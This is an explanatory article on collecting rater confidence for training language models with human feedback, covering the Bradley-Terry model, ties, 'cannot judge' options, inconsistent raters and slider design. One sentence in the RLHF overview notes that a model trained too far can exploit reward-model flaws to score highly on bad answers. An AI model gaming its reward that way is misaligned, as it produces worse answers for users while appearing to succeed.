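# Eliciting confidence and uncertainty from human raters

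## What a rater's answer records, and what "definiteness" means

Eliciting confidence from human raters means asking the people who judge an AI system's outputs how sure they are of their judgements, and storing their replies with the judgements. A rater may be a paid annotator, a specialist hired for a particular subject, or a user who clicks a thumbs-up under a chatbot's answer. Developers use these judgements to train AI systems, especially the large language models behind chatbots. On most rating forms, raters only choose the better of two answers or score a single answer, so a rater who checked every fact can leave the same record as one who guessed.

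Researchers have proposed many ways to elicit a rater's confidence, including percentages, sliders, verbal labels such as "fairly sure" and questions about the rater's own expertise. *Mapping out the Space of Human Feedback for Reinforcement Learning* (Metz, Lindner and colleagues, 2024) groups several of these under the term "definiteness". What the term covers depends on what happens to an answer after the rater submits it.

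### From answers to a trained model

Reinforcement learning is training by trial and error. A system acts, receives a number (the reward), and changes its behaviour to get more reward. In a video game, the score can serve as the reward. Nobody can write down a comparable score for a helpful answer, so developers turn to people. The simplest method would be for a person to give the reward after every action. Kaufmann, Ball and colleagues explain in *On the Challenges and Practices of Reinforcement Learning from Real Human Feedback* why developers seldom do this: people struggle to give consistent numbers, their time is expensive, and training needs far more rewards than they could supply.

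Developers therefore train a second model, the reward model, to predict how raters would judge, and use its predictions as rewards in place of the raters' own judgments. This is called reinforcement learning from human feedback, or RLHF. For language models it usually has three stages, as Liu, Shi and Sun describe in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026). Developers first fine-tune a model on example answers that people wrote. Next, raters compare the model's answers to the same prompt, and developers fit a reward model to the raters' choices. The reward model is often a language model too, with a new output layer that produces a single number. Finally, the language model writes many new answers, the reward model scores them, and an optimisation algorithm shifts the language model towards answers with high scores. Developers add a penalty for moving away from the starting model,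 because a model that moves too far may exploit flaws in the reward model and get high scores for bad answers.

Raters see only a small fraction of the outputs, and the reward model extrapolates from that fraction to the rest. If a guess was recorded as a firm preference, nothing in the last stage will reveal it. Some newer methods, such as direct preference optimization, skip the reward model and train the language model directly on the comparisons. They use the same formula for raters' choices, so they are also affected when the data doesn't show which preferences were guesses.

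### One pair of answers, judged both ways

Liu and colleagues take an example from PRISM, a dataset of people's feedback on many language models. The question was who the president of South Africa is. Flan-T5-XXL, an older model, answered "Jacob Zuma". GPT-4 answered that as of its last update the president was Cyril Ramaphosa, added that political positions can change, and suggested checking a recent source. The rater preferred GPT-4's answer.

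That preference is a relative judgement, which compares one item with another. An absolute judgement rates an item on its own. On a scale from 1 to 7, the same rater might have given "Jacob Zuma" a 2 and GPT-4's answer a 6. These scores would show that the rater found one answer poor and the other good, whereas the preference would look the same if both were poor or both were good. A preference is ordinal feedback, which gives only an order, while scores can be cardinal feedback if the size of the gap between 2 and 6 is meaningful.

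Separating absolute from relative feedback requires a convention, because a rater who scores fifty answers in a row will inevitably compare each with the ones before it. Metz, Lindner and colleagues count feedback as relative only where the rater explicitly contrasts items in an immediate shared context, so the fifty scores still count as absolute judgements.

Neither kind of record shows whether the rater knew who governs South Africa. A rater who didn't know could still have picked GPT-4's answer because it was longer or sounded careful.

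### The Bradley-Terry formula

Scores and comparisons enter training by different routes. With scores, developers can fit the reward model to the number itself and penalise it by the square of its error. Metz, Geiszl and colleagues (2025), in *Reward Learning from Multiple Feedback Types*, do this for ratings from 1 to 10. A comparison offers no number to predict, so developers need a rule that links hidden values to visible choices. The usual one is the Bradley-Terry model, which dates from 1952:

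$$P(A \text{ chosen over } B) = \frac{e^{r(A)}}{e^{r(A)} + e^{r(B)}} = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(r(A) - r(B))}}$$

Here r(A) and r(B) are the values of the two items. A difference of 1 gives 1/(1 + 0.368), or about a 73% chance that the rater chooses A. Equal values give 50%, a difference of 2 gives 88%, and a difference of 3 gives 95%. Because only the difference matters, values of 5 and 4 give the same 73% as values of 1 and 0, so comparisons alone can never show whether both items are good or both are bad. In training, developers search for the values that make the raters' actual choices as probable as possible.

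The formula never predicts a choice with complete certainty, but its uncertainty depends only on how close the two values are. Suppose 100 raters judge a pair and 73 choose A. Perhaps all of them find A a little better but sometimes choose B by mistake. Perhaps 46 know that A is better and the other 54 guess, and 27 of those pick A. Or perhaps 73 firmly prefer A and 27 firmly prefer B. The fitted difference is 1 in all three cases, though a developer who knew which case it was would treat them very differently.

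Developers often have only one rater's choice for a pair, rather than 100. Kaufmann, Keim and colleagues (2025) point out in *ResponseRank* that a single choice shows which option someone prefers, but not by how much. If a person picks an apple rather than an orange, and a banana rather than grapes, nobody can tell from this which of the two preferences is stronger. The reward model then has to infer the strength of each preference by generalising across other pairs.

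Raters often disagree. Kaufmann, Ball and colleagues cite a study by Ziegler and colleagues in which freelance raters agreed with the researchers on 38% of items in a sentiment task and 46% in a summarisation task. The researchers agreed with one another on only 60% of a small subset. Such disagreement can come from fatigue, distraction, misunderstanding the task, differences in expertise, a habit of clicking the same option, or honest differences of opinion, and the stored answers look the same whatever the cause.

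One fix is to give each rater a reliability parameter, β, which multiplies the difference in value inside the formula. At β = 0 the rater picks at random, and as β grows the choices follow the values more closely. But a difference of 2 judged by a rater with β = 0.5 produces the same 73% as a difference of 1 judged by a rater with β = 1, so developers can't tell from choices on one pair whether the rater is unreliable or the options are close in value. To distinguish the two, they need either many pairs that several raters have all judged or more information from the rater. Using a single β per rater also assumes that each person is equally reliable on every subject. Liu and colleagues call this restrictive, since the same person may judge some kinds of prompt well and others badly.

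Outsiders can do little to check what developers' rating forms record beyond the rater's choice. As of 2026, no open model has been released with both fully open human preference data and an account of how its developers collected the data, according to the online book *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*.

### Feedback as a measurement

Metz, Lindner and colleagues treat feedback as a measurement, with the same problems as any other measurement. A person's "feedback state" covers what they know and the circumstances in which they answer. A person in that state produces a raw signal, such as a click, a slider position or a spoken remark. A translation step then turns the signal into a target (the behaviour that the feedback concerns) and a value (a number, or a relation such as "better than"). This step is trivial for a click or a slider, because the signal already is the value. In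 the framework's running example, a household robot, the user might instead remark "I was not satisfied with the behavior". Software must then estimate how negative the remark is, which adds further error.

An interface can also collect contextual measurements, which concern the person or the session rather than the target. Examples are thinking time and a user's statement that their eyesight is bad and they may confuse small objects. Developers can use these measurements to train separate reward models for different groups of users, or give them to a single reward model as extra input.

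The framework then lists seven qualities of good feedback: expressiveness, ease, definiteness, context independence, precision, unbiasedness and informativeness. Definiteness is how well the measurement pins down the feedback, its context and its uncertainty. That definition is a little circular, but the two ends of the scale are clearer. The low end is feedback with "measurement quality unknown and user uncertainty unknown", and the high end is feedback whose "measurement uncertainty is known and tractable".

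So a rater can give definite feedback without being confident. "GPT-4's answer, but I'm only 55% sure" is quite definite because it records the rater's doubt. A click alone is less definite, even if the rater had no doubt, because nobody can tell it from a guess.

In their discussion of definiteness, Metz, Lindner and colleagues separate three sources of uncertainty. User uncertainty is the person's own, which they may be aware of and able to quantify, or may show indirectly by hesitating or going back to change an answer. Systematic uncertainty is inherent in the system and its learning process, and the researchers regard it as irreducible. Model uncertainty is the reward model's uncertainty about the human feedback. More feedback reduces the part of it that comes from having seen too little, but not the part that comes from the person and the system.

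The case of the 73 raters shows the difference. The margin of error on that 73% is about nine percentage points either way with 100 answers, and less than one point with 10,000. Collecting more answers doesn't change the split itself, or the fact that the 54 coin-tossers are answering at random.

The framework's claim that more information cannot reduce the uncertainty that comes from the human is too strong. More answers from the same raters cannot reduce it, but a rater who does not know who the president of South Africa is can look it up. A form that records doubt would at least show where looking things up is worth the time.

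### What definiteness leaves to precision and context independence

Two other qualities on the list are close to definiteness. Precision is consistency over repeated measurements. Context independence is the extent to which feedback is unaffected by context, such as the other items on the screen, the rater's earlier answers, the design of the form and the rater's culture.

Suppose a rater gives an answer a 4. The feedback is precise if the rater would give the same answer a 4 next week, and independent of context if the rater would give it a 4 whether the preceding answers were terrible or excellent. It is definite if the record shows how sure the rater was and under what conditions they gave the 4. If a rater is perfectly consistent but nobody knows whether that reflects knowledge or habit, the feedback is precise but not very definite. A rater who wavers between 3 and 5 and says so each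 time gives feedback that is less precise but more definite. Logging the order in which the answers appeared also makes the feedback more definite, but the ratings still depend on that order as much as before.

The framework does not keep the three entirely separate. Its definition of definiteness mentions context, and relative feedback has an advantage on all three: it is more definite, depends less on outside context because the second item serves as a fixed reference, and is probably the most consistent. Metz, Lindner and colleagues add to the overlap by grouping "confidence", "security", "verifiability", "understandability" and "perception quality", all terms from other papers, under definiteness. Evidence that raters agree more often on comparisons than on scores concerns precision, but not necessarily definiteness.

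### Three proposals and their support

Metz, Lindner and colleagues make three recommendations relevant to rating forms. The first is to let users quantify their uncertainty about a given target, with a slider or in ordinary language.

The second concerns the choice between comparing and scoring. They write that relative feedback "generally has higher definiteness", and so does absolute feedback that comes with a way to express confidence. They therefore group comparisons with scores that have a confidence field, and contrast both with bare scores. Even this narrower claim is open to dispute, since a bare "A is better" hides the rater's doubt as much as a bare 4 does.

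The third proposal is to measure things beyond the answer, such as the rater's expertise, background and familiarity with the task. Mouse movements and timings also belong here. One cited method asks raters extra questions to test their knowledge of the subject, so that developers can give a specialist's answer more weight on hard items. Another asks raters how easily they can tell two items apart.

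These proposals come from a literature survey, with papers going back to 1996, and from discussion among experts. The paper reports no experiment for any of them. The framework often uses tentative phrases elsewhere, such as "we hypothesize" and "might", but it qualifies the sentence on relative feedback only with "generally". In their closing discussion, Metz, Lindner and colleagues call for experiments with human subjects and warn against judging the quality of feedback by gut feeling.

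The paper was revised in 2025, but ETH Zurich's research repository still lists it as a working paper, and Metz's own publication list gives it as a preprint. *RLHF-Blender* (2023), from largely the same group, already provided a tool for the experiments. It is a configurable interface for studying how people give different types of feedback and how human factors affect the result.

In the nearest thing to a test, Metz, Geiszl and colleagues simulated feedback instead of collecting it from people. They covered six types, including ratings and comparisons, in ten standard reinforcement learning environments, such as walking robots and motorway driving. They computed the ratings and comparisons from the environment's true reward, and took demonstrations and corrections from expert agents they had already trained. For ratings they sorted stretches of behaviour into ten equal-width bins, and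 for comparisons they checked which of two stretches earned more. They trained reward models on each type, trained agents on those reward models, and repeated parts of the work with noisy feedback. Across the environments, other types matched or beat comparisons, which they describe as a challenge to the "presumed superiority of comparative feedback". As the noise grew, the match with the true reward fell more for reward models trained on ratings or comparisons than for those trained on descriptions of features.

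This counts against a general advantage for comparisons in training, at least in simulation. We can learn little about definiteness from it, because simulated raters have no doubts to record or hide, and the researchers chose the amount of noise. They also left out pairs whose rewards differed by less than a tenth of a standard deviation, where a human rater would be most likely to hesitate. Kaufmann, Keim and colleagues, including Metz, later trained reward models using response times and agreement between raters as signs of how strong a preference is, but those response times were also simulated.

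## Confidence, strength of preference, indifference and having no opinion

Suppose a form asks which of two answers, A or B, is better. Four raters, each looking at a different pair, might be in these positions:

- A and B are the same email, except that B misspells a word. The rater is sure that A is slightly better.
- A and B give different doses of a medicine for a child. The rater half-remembers A's dose from a leaflet and is about 75% sure of it. If the memory is right, A is far better, because B's dose is dangerous.
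- Asked for 12 × 12, A and B both reply "144". The rater is sure that they are equal.
- A and B are Hungarian translations of a poem, and the rater reads no Hungarian. The rater has no opinion.

The email and the medicine differ in two ways. One is confidence, which is how probable a rater thinks it is that their own answer is right. The other is preference strength, which is how much better a rater thinks one option is than the other. Common rating forms have room for one of these at most:

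| What the rater thinks | Forced choice of A or B | Choice of A, B or "equal" | Slider from −10 (B far better) to +10 (A far better) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sure that A is slightly better (email) | A | A | +1 |
| Fairly sure that A is far better (medicine) | A | A | +8, or about +4 if the rater allows for doubt |
| Sure that they are equal (144) | A or B at random | Equal | 0 |
| No opinion (Hungarian) | A or B at random | Equal, or a guess | 0, or wherever the slider started |

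The +4 is the average of two possibilities weighted by their probabilities, a 75% chance that A is better by 8 and a 25% chance that B is better by 8 (0.75 × 8 − 0.25 × 8 = 4). A rater who was certain that A was moderately better would also mark +4, but the rater with the medicine thinks the difference is 8 in one direction or the other.

Separating all four takes two questions, one about how much better and one about how sure, plus a way to decline to answer.

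### Ties and "cannot judge"

Many developers do add a middle option, but they often give it more than one meaning. The rater instructions in *Aya Model* (2024), which describes a multilingual language model, offer "Both good", "Both bad" and "Incomprehensible prompt", and ask raters to use ties sparingly, "only if you really can't decide". A rater who can't decide therefore has to mark both answers as good or both as bad. *Learning When to Trust via Selective Context Preference Optimization* (2026) has a separate "Tie" option, but its fourth option, "Both bad / cannot judge", combines a firm verdict with the lack of one. The lowest grade on the answer scale for Llama 2, Meta's 2023 language model, similarly combines "negligibly better" with "unsure".

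*PairPref* (2026) had two annotators pick all the acceptable replies in each of 400 situations and let them mark uncertainty separately from finding no reply acceptable. Both found no acceptable reply in 20 situations, and at least one did in 46. If the form had combined the two options, readers of the data could not have distinguished these judgments from uncertainty.

Ties can also get lost after raters submit them. For *Command A* (2025), a language model for businesses, raters chose on a five-point scale from "much better" for one answer to "much better" for the other, with "Tie" in the middle. The developers then counted a tie as half a win and ignored the difference between "slightly" and "much". They kept the five-point scale because it helped annotators feel confident in their ratings, although the ranking of the models came out the same. In the data behind *The PRISM Alignment Dataset*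 (2024), when a rater gives two answers the same top score, one is randomly marked as chosen.

Researchers disagree about what users mean by a draw on "arena" websites, where people put a question to two anonymous models and vote for the better answer or declare a draw. The usual rating systems treat a draw as evidence that the two models are equally good, but Tang, Zhang and colleagues (2025) doubt this in *Drawing Conclusions from Draws*. Draws made up 30–40% of votes in their three datasets. When they stopped updating the models' ratings after draws, predictions of later votes improved by about 1–3% in relative terms, while dropping the same number of votes at random made no difference. Draws were about 37% more likely on the easiest questions and 35% more likely on the most objective ones, but their frequency was almost unrelated to how close the two models' ratings were.

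*How Many Human Judgments Are Enough?* (2026) reports the opposite result on that last point. Across pairs of models in Chatbot Arena, the median tie rate was 11.4%, but it rose to 21.1% for closely matched pairs. The results may differ partly because the two analyses counted different votes as ties, as the gap between 11% and 30–40% suggests. But both patterns are plausible, because users can cast the same tie vote for different reasons. On an easy question, both models may be plainly right, as with 12 × 12. With closely matched models, some users probably can't see a difference that exists.

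### Why Bradley-Terry ties confidence to strength

*Beyond Ordinal Preferences* (Whitfill and Slocum, 2025) shows how a form that records only choices can miss how much an improvement matters. It compares removing an obvious spelling error from a text with replacing dangerously wrong medical advice with correct advice. Nearly everyone prefers the improved version in both cases. If 99 out of 100 raters prefer it each time, the Bradley-Terry model gives both improvements the same difference in value, 4.6, although correcting the medical advice could save a life.

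This matters when a developer has to trade quality on one prompt against quality on another. Whitfill and Slocum imagine a model A that corrects the medical error and a model B that is slightly more polished on two other prompts. If the correction is worth 100 and each improvement in polish is worth 0.2, A is better by 99.6 overall, but B wins two of the three comparisons. They prove that no training method can always find the best model from ordinal feedback alone.

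One way to derive the formula is to suppose that a rater perceives the value of each answer with some random error and picks whichever seems higher. The standard version assumes the same typical error for every pair, which is why only a large difference in value can make raters nearly unanimous, and why the formula uses the same number for confidence and strength of preference. But a spelling mistake is easy to see even when it matters little. The random error for that pair is tiny, so a difference of 0.2 is enough to make raters nearly unanimous.

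In the medicine example, the formula underestimates the difference. If each rater has a 75% chance of remembering the right dose, about 75 out of 100 will choose A, and the fitted difference is only 1.1. A mild preference for one writing style over another could produce the same split.

Votes also rarely distinguish one large difference from another. A difference of 7 predicts that 99.9% of raters choose A, and a difference of 14 predicts 99.9999%. Telling these apart would take many thousands of votes on one pair, which developers seldom have.

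The assumption is more reasonable when the pairs are similar and raters judge them by the same standard. People who compare weights by hand often confuse 100 grams with 105 but hardly ever 100 with 200, and small differences between answers can be hard to see in the same way. In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), ten participants judged the same pairs of chatbot answers again after three days, without seeing their earlier choices. They were less consistent about which answer they preferred when they had first said "slightly better" than when they had said "much better". The researchers then used only the "much better" pairs to test their models. The sample is very small, but the result fits the idea that weak preferences are usually also uncertain.

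The word "usually" is a problem because the exceptions include cases like the medicine. Methods that infer strength from agreement among raters, as Kaufmann and colleagues do with one of their signals, have the same weakness. Everyone agrees about the spelling error, so these methods would rank that preference among the strongest. Kaufmann and colleagues also tried the raters' own labels, "slight" or "clear", as a signal, but compared them only within one person's answers because people may differ on where "slight" ends and "clear" begins.

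### One rater's doubt and disagreement among raters

Agreement among raters is also a poor measure of how sure each of them is. Collins, Bhatt and Weller (2022), in *Eliciting and Learning with Soft Labels from Every Annotator*, describe an image that every annotator thinks is 51% likely to show one thing and 49% likely to show another. If each annotator can give only one label, they all choose the more likely one, and the vote is unanimous even though each of them is barely convinced.

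Collins and colleagues address this by asking each person for probabilities and averaging them. The result is a soft label, which spreads probability over several answers instead of naming one. Here it would be 51% truck and 49% car, which is much closer to what the annotators think. But the average would be the same if 51 people were certain of the truck and 49 were certain of the car, so developers need to keep the individual answers to tell the two cases apart.

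When annotators are all unsure, better information, such as a sharper photograph, might settle the question. It would help less when they are certain but disagree, especially on a question of values, like whether a joke is offensive.

Reward models can also fail to learn the disagreement between raters that is present in their training data. *Diverging Preferences* (2024) examined the gap that reward models predicted between the better and the worse answer in a pair. The gap was about as large when raters had disagreed as when they had agreed, even for reward models trained on every rater's label.

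### Answers without a preference behind them

The raters discussed so far knew whether they had a view. Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, argue that many answers in feedback data come from people who had no real preference until they were asked for one. Survey researchers have studied this since 1964, when the political scientist Philip Converse showed that people's answers to the same political question at different times were often only weakly related. Many respondents apparently had no opinion but answered anyway, to be cooperative or to avoid looking ignorant. According to survey research cited by Ghafouri and colleagues, adding an "I don't know" option can dramatically change the distribution of answers.

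Ghafouri and colleagues place raters' answers on a spectrum by how much they reveal about the rater's values. Non-attitudes are at the bottom. They reveal nothing, and Ghafouri and colleagues recommend excluding them or giving them less weight. Constructed preferences are further up. A person puts these together on the spot from whatever stands out, so they carry some information, but a different wording might have produced a different answer. Genuine preferences are at the top. They stay stable over time and across wordings, and developers can train on them. A fourth category, measurement artifacts, covers misread answers and misunderstood scales, and the remedy is to fix the form or screen the raters. Ghafouri and colleagues accept that many judgements are genuine, especially where one answer is clearly better. They worry mostly about value-laden or unfamiliar questions.

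One answer alone can't show where it belongs on the spectrum, so they propose four checks:

- Show the same item again later. Unstable scores suggest a non-attitude.
- Show the same request in different words. Sensitivity to the wording suggests a constructed preference.
- Show the same two answers in the opposite order. A changed choice suggests that the rater is taking shortcuts.
- Compare answers to several items about the same value, to see whether the rater has a coherent position.

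Raters can pass all of these checks and still understand the question differently. For example, one may take "helpful" to mean informative while another takes it to mean comforting.

Ghafouri and colleagues applied the first two checks to PRISM, an existing dataset in which 1,500 people from 75 countries scored chatbot answers on a slider from "Terrible" to "Perfect", without seeing the number. They found 44 cases in which one person had scored the same answer to the same prompt from the same model at least 15 points apart on the 100-point scale. They classified 25 as non-attitudes, 14 as constructed preferences, 4 as artifacts and 1 as a genuine but unsettled preference. One rater gave the reply "Hi there! How can I help you today?" scores of 10, 50 and 100 on three occasions. Another gave 87 and then 54 to a neutral answer about whether Kanye West is a good role model. A reader could find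 that answer either balanced or evasive.

These 44 cases can't show how common non-attitudes are, because the researchers selected them for being inconsistent. The researchers also report that the median PRISM rater was inconsistent on 56% of similar pairs. That figure seems to include different answers to the same prompt, which often deserve different scores.

For the other dataset, *PluriHarms*, Li, Mire and colleagues (2026) asked 100 people to score 150 prompts from 0 to 100 for how harmful it would be if an AI assistant answered them. Ghafouri and colleagues picked out seven pairs of similar prompts, and judged three of the pairs to be the same request in different words. A rater's two scores for such a pair were within 15 points of each other 71% of the time and more than 30 points apart 17% of the time. One rater gave 100 to one request for help in overriding a nuclear reactor's safety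 systems and 0 to the other version. In each of the remaining four pairs, the researchers judged one prompt to be more harmful, but 8% of the time raters scored the other prompt more than 15 points higher.

One researcher decided which pairs were equivalent, and the reactor pair is debatable. Raters gave one version an average score of 80 and the other 65, so as a group they saw a difference. The milder-sounding version mentions maximising power output, which some raters may have read as ordinary engineering.

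### What filtering inconsistent raters changes

Ghafouri and colleagues, using a different measure, argue that raters' inconsistency doesn't average out. They grouped the PluriHarms prompts by theme, such as privacy or self-harm, and divided the variation in each rater's scores within a theme by the variation in random sets of the same rater's scores. A ratio near 1 means that the scores within a theme are as scattered as a random selection. Most raters were below 1, but more inconsistent raters tended to give lower harm scores, with a correlation of −0.65 between inconsistency and average score. They report that filtering out highly inconsistent raters changes the majority verdict on harm for 18.6% of prompts and moves mean ratings by over 13 points out of 100.

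Their appendix supports smaller effects. The 13 points are the gap between the more consistent half of the raters and the less consistent half, so removing one half would move the overall mean by only about half as much. For the verdicts, they repeatedly drew five raters and counted a prompt as harmful if most of them scored it above the midpoint. Using only the more consistent half changed the verdict on 17 of the 150 prompts (11%), and using only the less consistent half changed it on 11 prompts. The 18.6% looks like the sum of these two counts, since 28 out of 150 is 18.67%.

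Even 11% is a lot for a dataset about safety, although Li and colleagues deliberately chose many borderline prompts, where a majority flips easily. A more serious problem is that the ratio can make careful raters look inconsistent. Li and colleagues had a language model write versions of each request that ranged from harmless to clearly harmful, then selected prompts from across that range. A rater who carefully separates mild from severe requests about self-harm will therefore have varied scores within that theme, while one who gives all of them 90 will look both consistent and strict. This could explain some of the link between consistency and severity, and it has nothing to do with whether anyone's preferences are genuine.

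### Other explanations for the inconsistency

The simplest alternative explanation is that raters weren't paying attention. Ghafouri and colleagues reply that the inconsistency persists among people who passed attention checks and scored the clear cases sensibly, and that it varies with wording and content. The PluriHarms data partly support this. Li and colleagues excluded eight people who failed any of three attention checks, and the rest gave average scores of 92 to clearly harmful prompts and 7 to clearly harmless ones. But such checks catch people who are careless throughout, and someone who passes all three can still misread one prompt out of 150.

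The reply is weaker for PRISM. The researchers themselves attributed some of the 44 cases to careless reading, such as a score of 47 for an answer that merely repeated the prompt. They also used the type of content to decide what an inconsistency meant. They labelled all 18 cases involving greetings and similar small talk as non-attitudes, but none of those involving opinions or values. An accidental slip on the slider would therefore be labelled differently depending on the type of content.

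The other answers on the screen may also affect a score. *PRISM-X* (Kirk, Liu and colleagues, 2026) describes how PRISM participants scored up to four answers side by side at the start of a conversation and two at a time after that. A rater whose taste hasn't changed might give "Hi there!" 100 beside three clumsy greetings and 50 beside three warmer ones.

Kirk and colleagues' results suggest that people's general views are steadier than their individual scores. Two years after the original study, they brought back 530 participants and showed them what they had written about how an AI should behave, and 92% agreed that it still reflected their preferences. The same people also talked to four models, then scored and ranked them. The model they scored highest was the one they ranked first only 68.8% of the time, compared with 25% by chance. Real preferences measured with a fair amount of error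 would look much like this, and so would some of the constructed preferences in the middle of Ghafouri and colleagues' spectrum.

Ambiguous questions are harder to rule out, because consistency checks can't detect them. Ghafouri and colleagues suggest writing concrete rubrics and interviewing raters about how they understood the criteria.

Another objection is that better statistics could account for all this, for example by giving each rater and each item its own noise level. Ghafouri and colleagues answer that a noisy preference and a missing one need different treatment, since averaging cannot recover a preference that nobody had. That seems right in principle, but it is unknown whether it matters in practice. They acknowledge that nobody has yet shown that filtering or reweighting with their checks produces a better reward model.

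Their cheapest recommendation is to put "unsure" or "cannot judge" on the form, track how often raters use it, and not penalise them for it. Heavy use on one item may mean that the question is unclear. A high rate for one person is harder to interpret, because tired raters can also use the option to finish faster. They also recommend repeating 5–8% of each rater's items, with at least 20 other items before each repeat. Repeating 5% of a $5,000 job would cost about $250.

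## Confidence reported as a number

A "cannot judge" option works for raters who have no opinion, but most doubt is partial. The rater who half-remembered the dose of a medicine was about 75% sure, and a form that asks for a number can record that. But the number also depends on the form, because people answer differently depending on where a slider starts and whether it has marks along it.

### Three ways to ask

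The most direct way to collect confidence as a number is to put a text box under a question such as "How likely is it that your choice is right, from 0 to 100%?" The answer is already a probability, so developers can compare it with how often the rater is right. But the rater has to turn a feeling into a figure without a visual guide, and many people enter a round number.

A scale with fixed points, such as nine buttons from "not at all sure" to "completely sure", is less demanding because the rater only has to judge how sure they are of each answer compared with their others. But the points have no agreed meaning. The answers one person rates 7 may be right nine times out of ten, and another person's only six times out of ten, so a developer who wants probabilities has to work them out from data.

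With a continuous slider, the rater drags a handle along a line, judging a distance instead of choosing a number. The software records the position to the nearest hundredth of the line or finer, even if the rater only meant "fairly sure".

When raters choose between only two options, the designer also has to choose a range for the confidence scale. If the rater first picks A and then gives a confidence, the sensible range is 50% to 100%, because anyone below 50% should have picked B. Some forms combine the two questions in one scale from "certainly B" to "certainly A". This saves a step, but the midpoint is as ambiguous as a tie. A hurried rater may also mistake the scale for a slider that measures how much better one option is, since the two look much alike.

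### A nine-point scale for comparing summaries

Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues at OpenAI used the combined form in *Learning to summarize from human feedback* (2020), an early large RLHF project for language models. They trained models to summarise Reddit posts and released 64,832 comparisons between summaries. Raters first wrote down what they took each summary to mean without seeing the post, which brought out ambiguities they might otherwise have missed. They then marked on a nine-point scale how confident they were that summary A was better than B, or the reverse.

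The researchers allowed for raters using the scale differently. They judged some of the pairs themselves and calculated a threshold for each rater, above which they expected that rater's answers to match their own 80% of the time. A cautious rater might pass the threshold with a mild preference for one summary, while a bold rater might pass it only at the ends of the scale. The method makes raters' confidence comparable without asking them to think in percentages, but it needs a set of reference answers.

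Stiennon and colleagues used these thresholds to choose between reward models. They trained several and kept the one that best predicted raters' choices on held-out pairs, counting only choices made with confidence above the threshold. This is sensible because a reward model that disagrees with a rater's guess may well be right. They trained the models only on the raters' choices, not on their confidence.

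Stiennon and colleagues also tried leaving low-confidence answers out of the training data. These answers improved the reward model less than confident ones did, but they "were still better to include than to omit". Removing the raters who agreed least with the researchers didn't help either. The paper gives no figures for these tests.

A standard formula from information theory suggests why hesitant answers are still worth keeping. If a rater picks the better of two equally likely options with probability p, the answer carries this many bits of information:

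$$I(p) = 1 + p\log_2 p + (1-p)\log_2(1-p)$$

An answer that is right 80% of the time carries 0.28 bits of information, and one that is right 60% of the time carries 0.03. The hesitant answer is about a tenth as informative, but discarding it saves no money because the developer has already paid for it.

The 80% standard measures agreement with the researchers, who agreed with one another only 73% of the time on one sample of pairs. Their agreement ranged from about 65% on the hardest comparisons to 80% on the easiest. Answers above the threshold therefore probably come mostly from easy pairs, where the better summary is obvious. A developer who uses those answers to select reward models learns little about how the models handle difficult pairs.

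### Where the handle starts

The best experiments on sliders come from survey and consumer research. Because they concern opinions, estimates and shades of grey rather than confidence, they can show what kinds of distortion to expect on a confidence slider, but not how large each would be.

A slider's handle usually has a starting position, which can affect how many questions people answer. Buskirk, Saunders and Michaud (2015), in *Are Sliders Too Slick for Surveys?*, surveyed 3,598 people in the United States about their car insurance. Some answered 22 questions with ordinary radio buttons. Others used sliders whose handle started at the left, in the middle, at the right or just outside the scale. When the handle started at the right, people left an average of seven or eight of the 22 questions unanswered. When it started in the middle, they left about as many unanswered on five-point scales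 and about three fewer on eleven-point scales.

Many of these people probably agreed with the position of the handle and saw no reason to move it. The instructions were to click it in that case, but an untouched slider evidently counted as a skipped question. The recorded answers fit this explanation. On five-point scales, when the handle started in the middle, people chose the middle point about 85% less often than with the other formats, and the two highest points nearly 30% more often. When it started on the right, they chose the high points about 15% less often than with radio buttons.

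The missing answers came disproportionately from people with one opinion. On a confidence slider that starts at 50%, they would come from the most unsure raters, and the remaining data would make the raters look more confident than they were.

If a slider starts at 50% and an untouched handle counts as an answer, raters who skipped the question look the same as raters who meant 50%. People who do respond may also be drawn to the starting value. *Where Should I Start?* reports four web survey experiments, each with 490 to 3,744 participants. On sliders with 101 points, significantly more people answered exactly 25, 50, 75 or 100 when the handle started there. On sliders with 7 or 21 points, the starting position had no consistent effect.

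Another option is to hide the handle until the rater clicks on the line. In the same experiments, this left few gaps on the 7-point and 21-point scales but more on the 101-point scale. For confidence, these results support using a hidden handle and a 21-point scale, which runs from 0 to 100% in steps of 5%. Finer steps would add little, because few raters can tell 71% from 73%.

Dragging a slider can itself affect people's answers. *Clicks, Drags, and Whips* (Blumberg, 2025) describes ten experiments by the marketing researchers Melanie Brucks and Jonathan Levav, with nearly 23,000 participants. In the first, everyone began at the same end of the scale, and half clicked a button while half dragged a slider. Those who dragged gave answers closer to the start, rating the statement "I am bossy" 3.77 on average on a scale from 1 to 8, against 4.02 for those who clicked. When the researchers moved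 the start to the right, answers moved to the right too.

People with sliders began moving the handle sooner than others clicked, but took about as long to settle on an answer. This suggests that they made up their minds while dragging and so gave some attention to every point they passed, which may explain the effect. The effect is small, since a quarter of a point is less than 4% of that scale, but it shifts everyone's answers in the same direction, so collecting more answers won't average it out.

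### Tick marks, round numbers and the ends of the line

Lines and labels on the slider matter at least as much as the starting position. *The Effect of Visual Appearance on the Performance of Continuous Sliders and Visual Analogue Scales* (Matejka, Glueck and colleagues, 2016) tested different lines and labels with 2,000 online workers, who gave 250,000 answers. In the main task, each person placed 50 shades of grey on a slider from "White" to "Black", four times each. The shades were equally far apart to the eye, so unbiased answers would have spread evenly, or at least smoothly, along the slider. Each person saw only one slider design, and the handle always moved freely.

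On a line with five tick marks, the midpoint received more than 5.5 times as many answers as an even spread would have given it, and answers also clustered at the other marks. Making the marks fainter hardly helped. With 21 marks, the peak at the midpoint fell to 2.2 times the expected number, but smaller peaks appeared at the other marks. A plain line worked better, though answers still bunched slightly in the middle.

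Displaying the current value above the slider handle produced spikes at 10%, 50%, 75% and other round values in the percentages raters gave. Maineri, Bison and Luijkx (2019), in *Slider bars in multi-device web surveys*, also found more rounding with a numeric display among students at the University of Trento.

Rounding does little harm if the rater had only a rough figure in mind, as most raters of chatbot answers presumably do. It matters more if a developer sets a cut-off at a round number. If many raters report 75% to mean "fairly sure", changing the rule from keeping answers above 74% to keeping answers above 75% will discard every answer they rated 75%.

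People who do have an exact figure in mind need some guidance on the line. In a second task, Matejka and colleagues named a percentage and asked people to find it. The slider with a live display was the most precise but one of the slowest. On a line labelled at every quarter, people tended to place their answer too far from the nearest label. When asked for 69%, they landed almost three points too low on average. On a line with eleven unlabelled tick marks, some people miscounted and ended up exactly one mark away.

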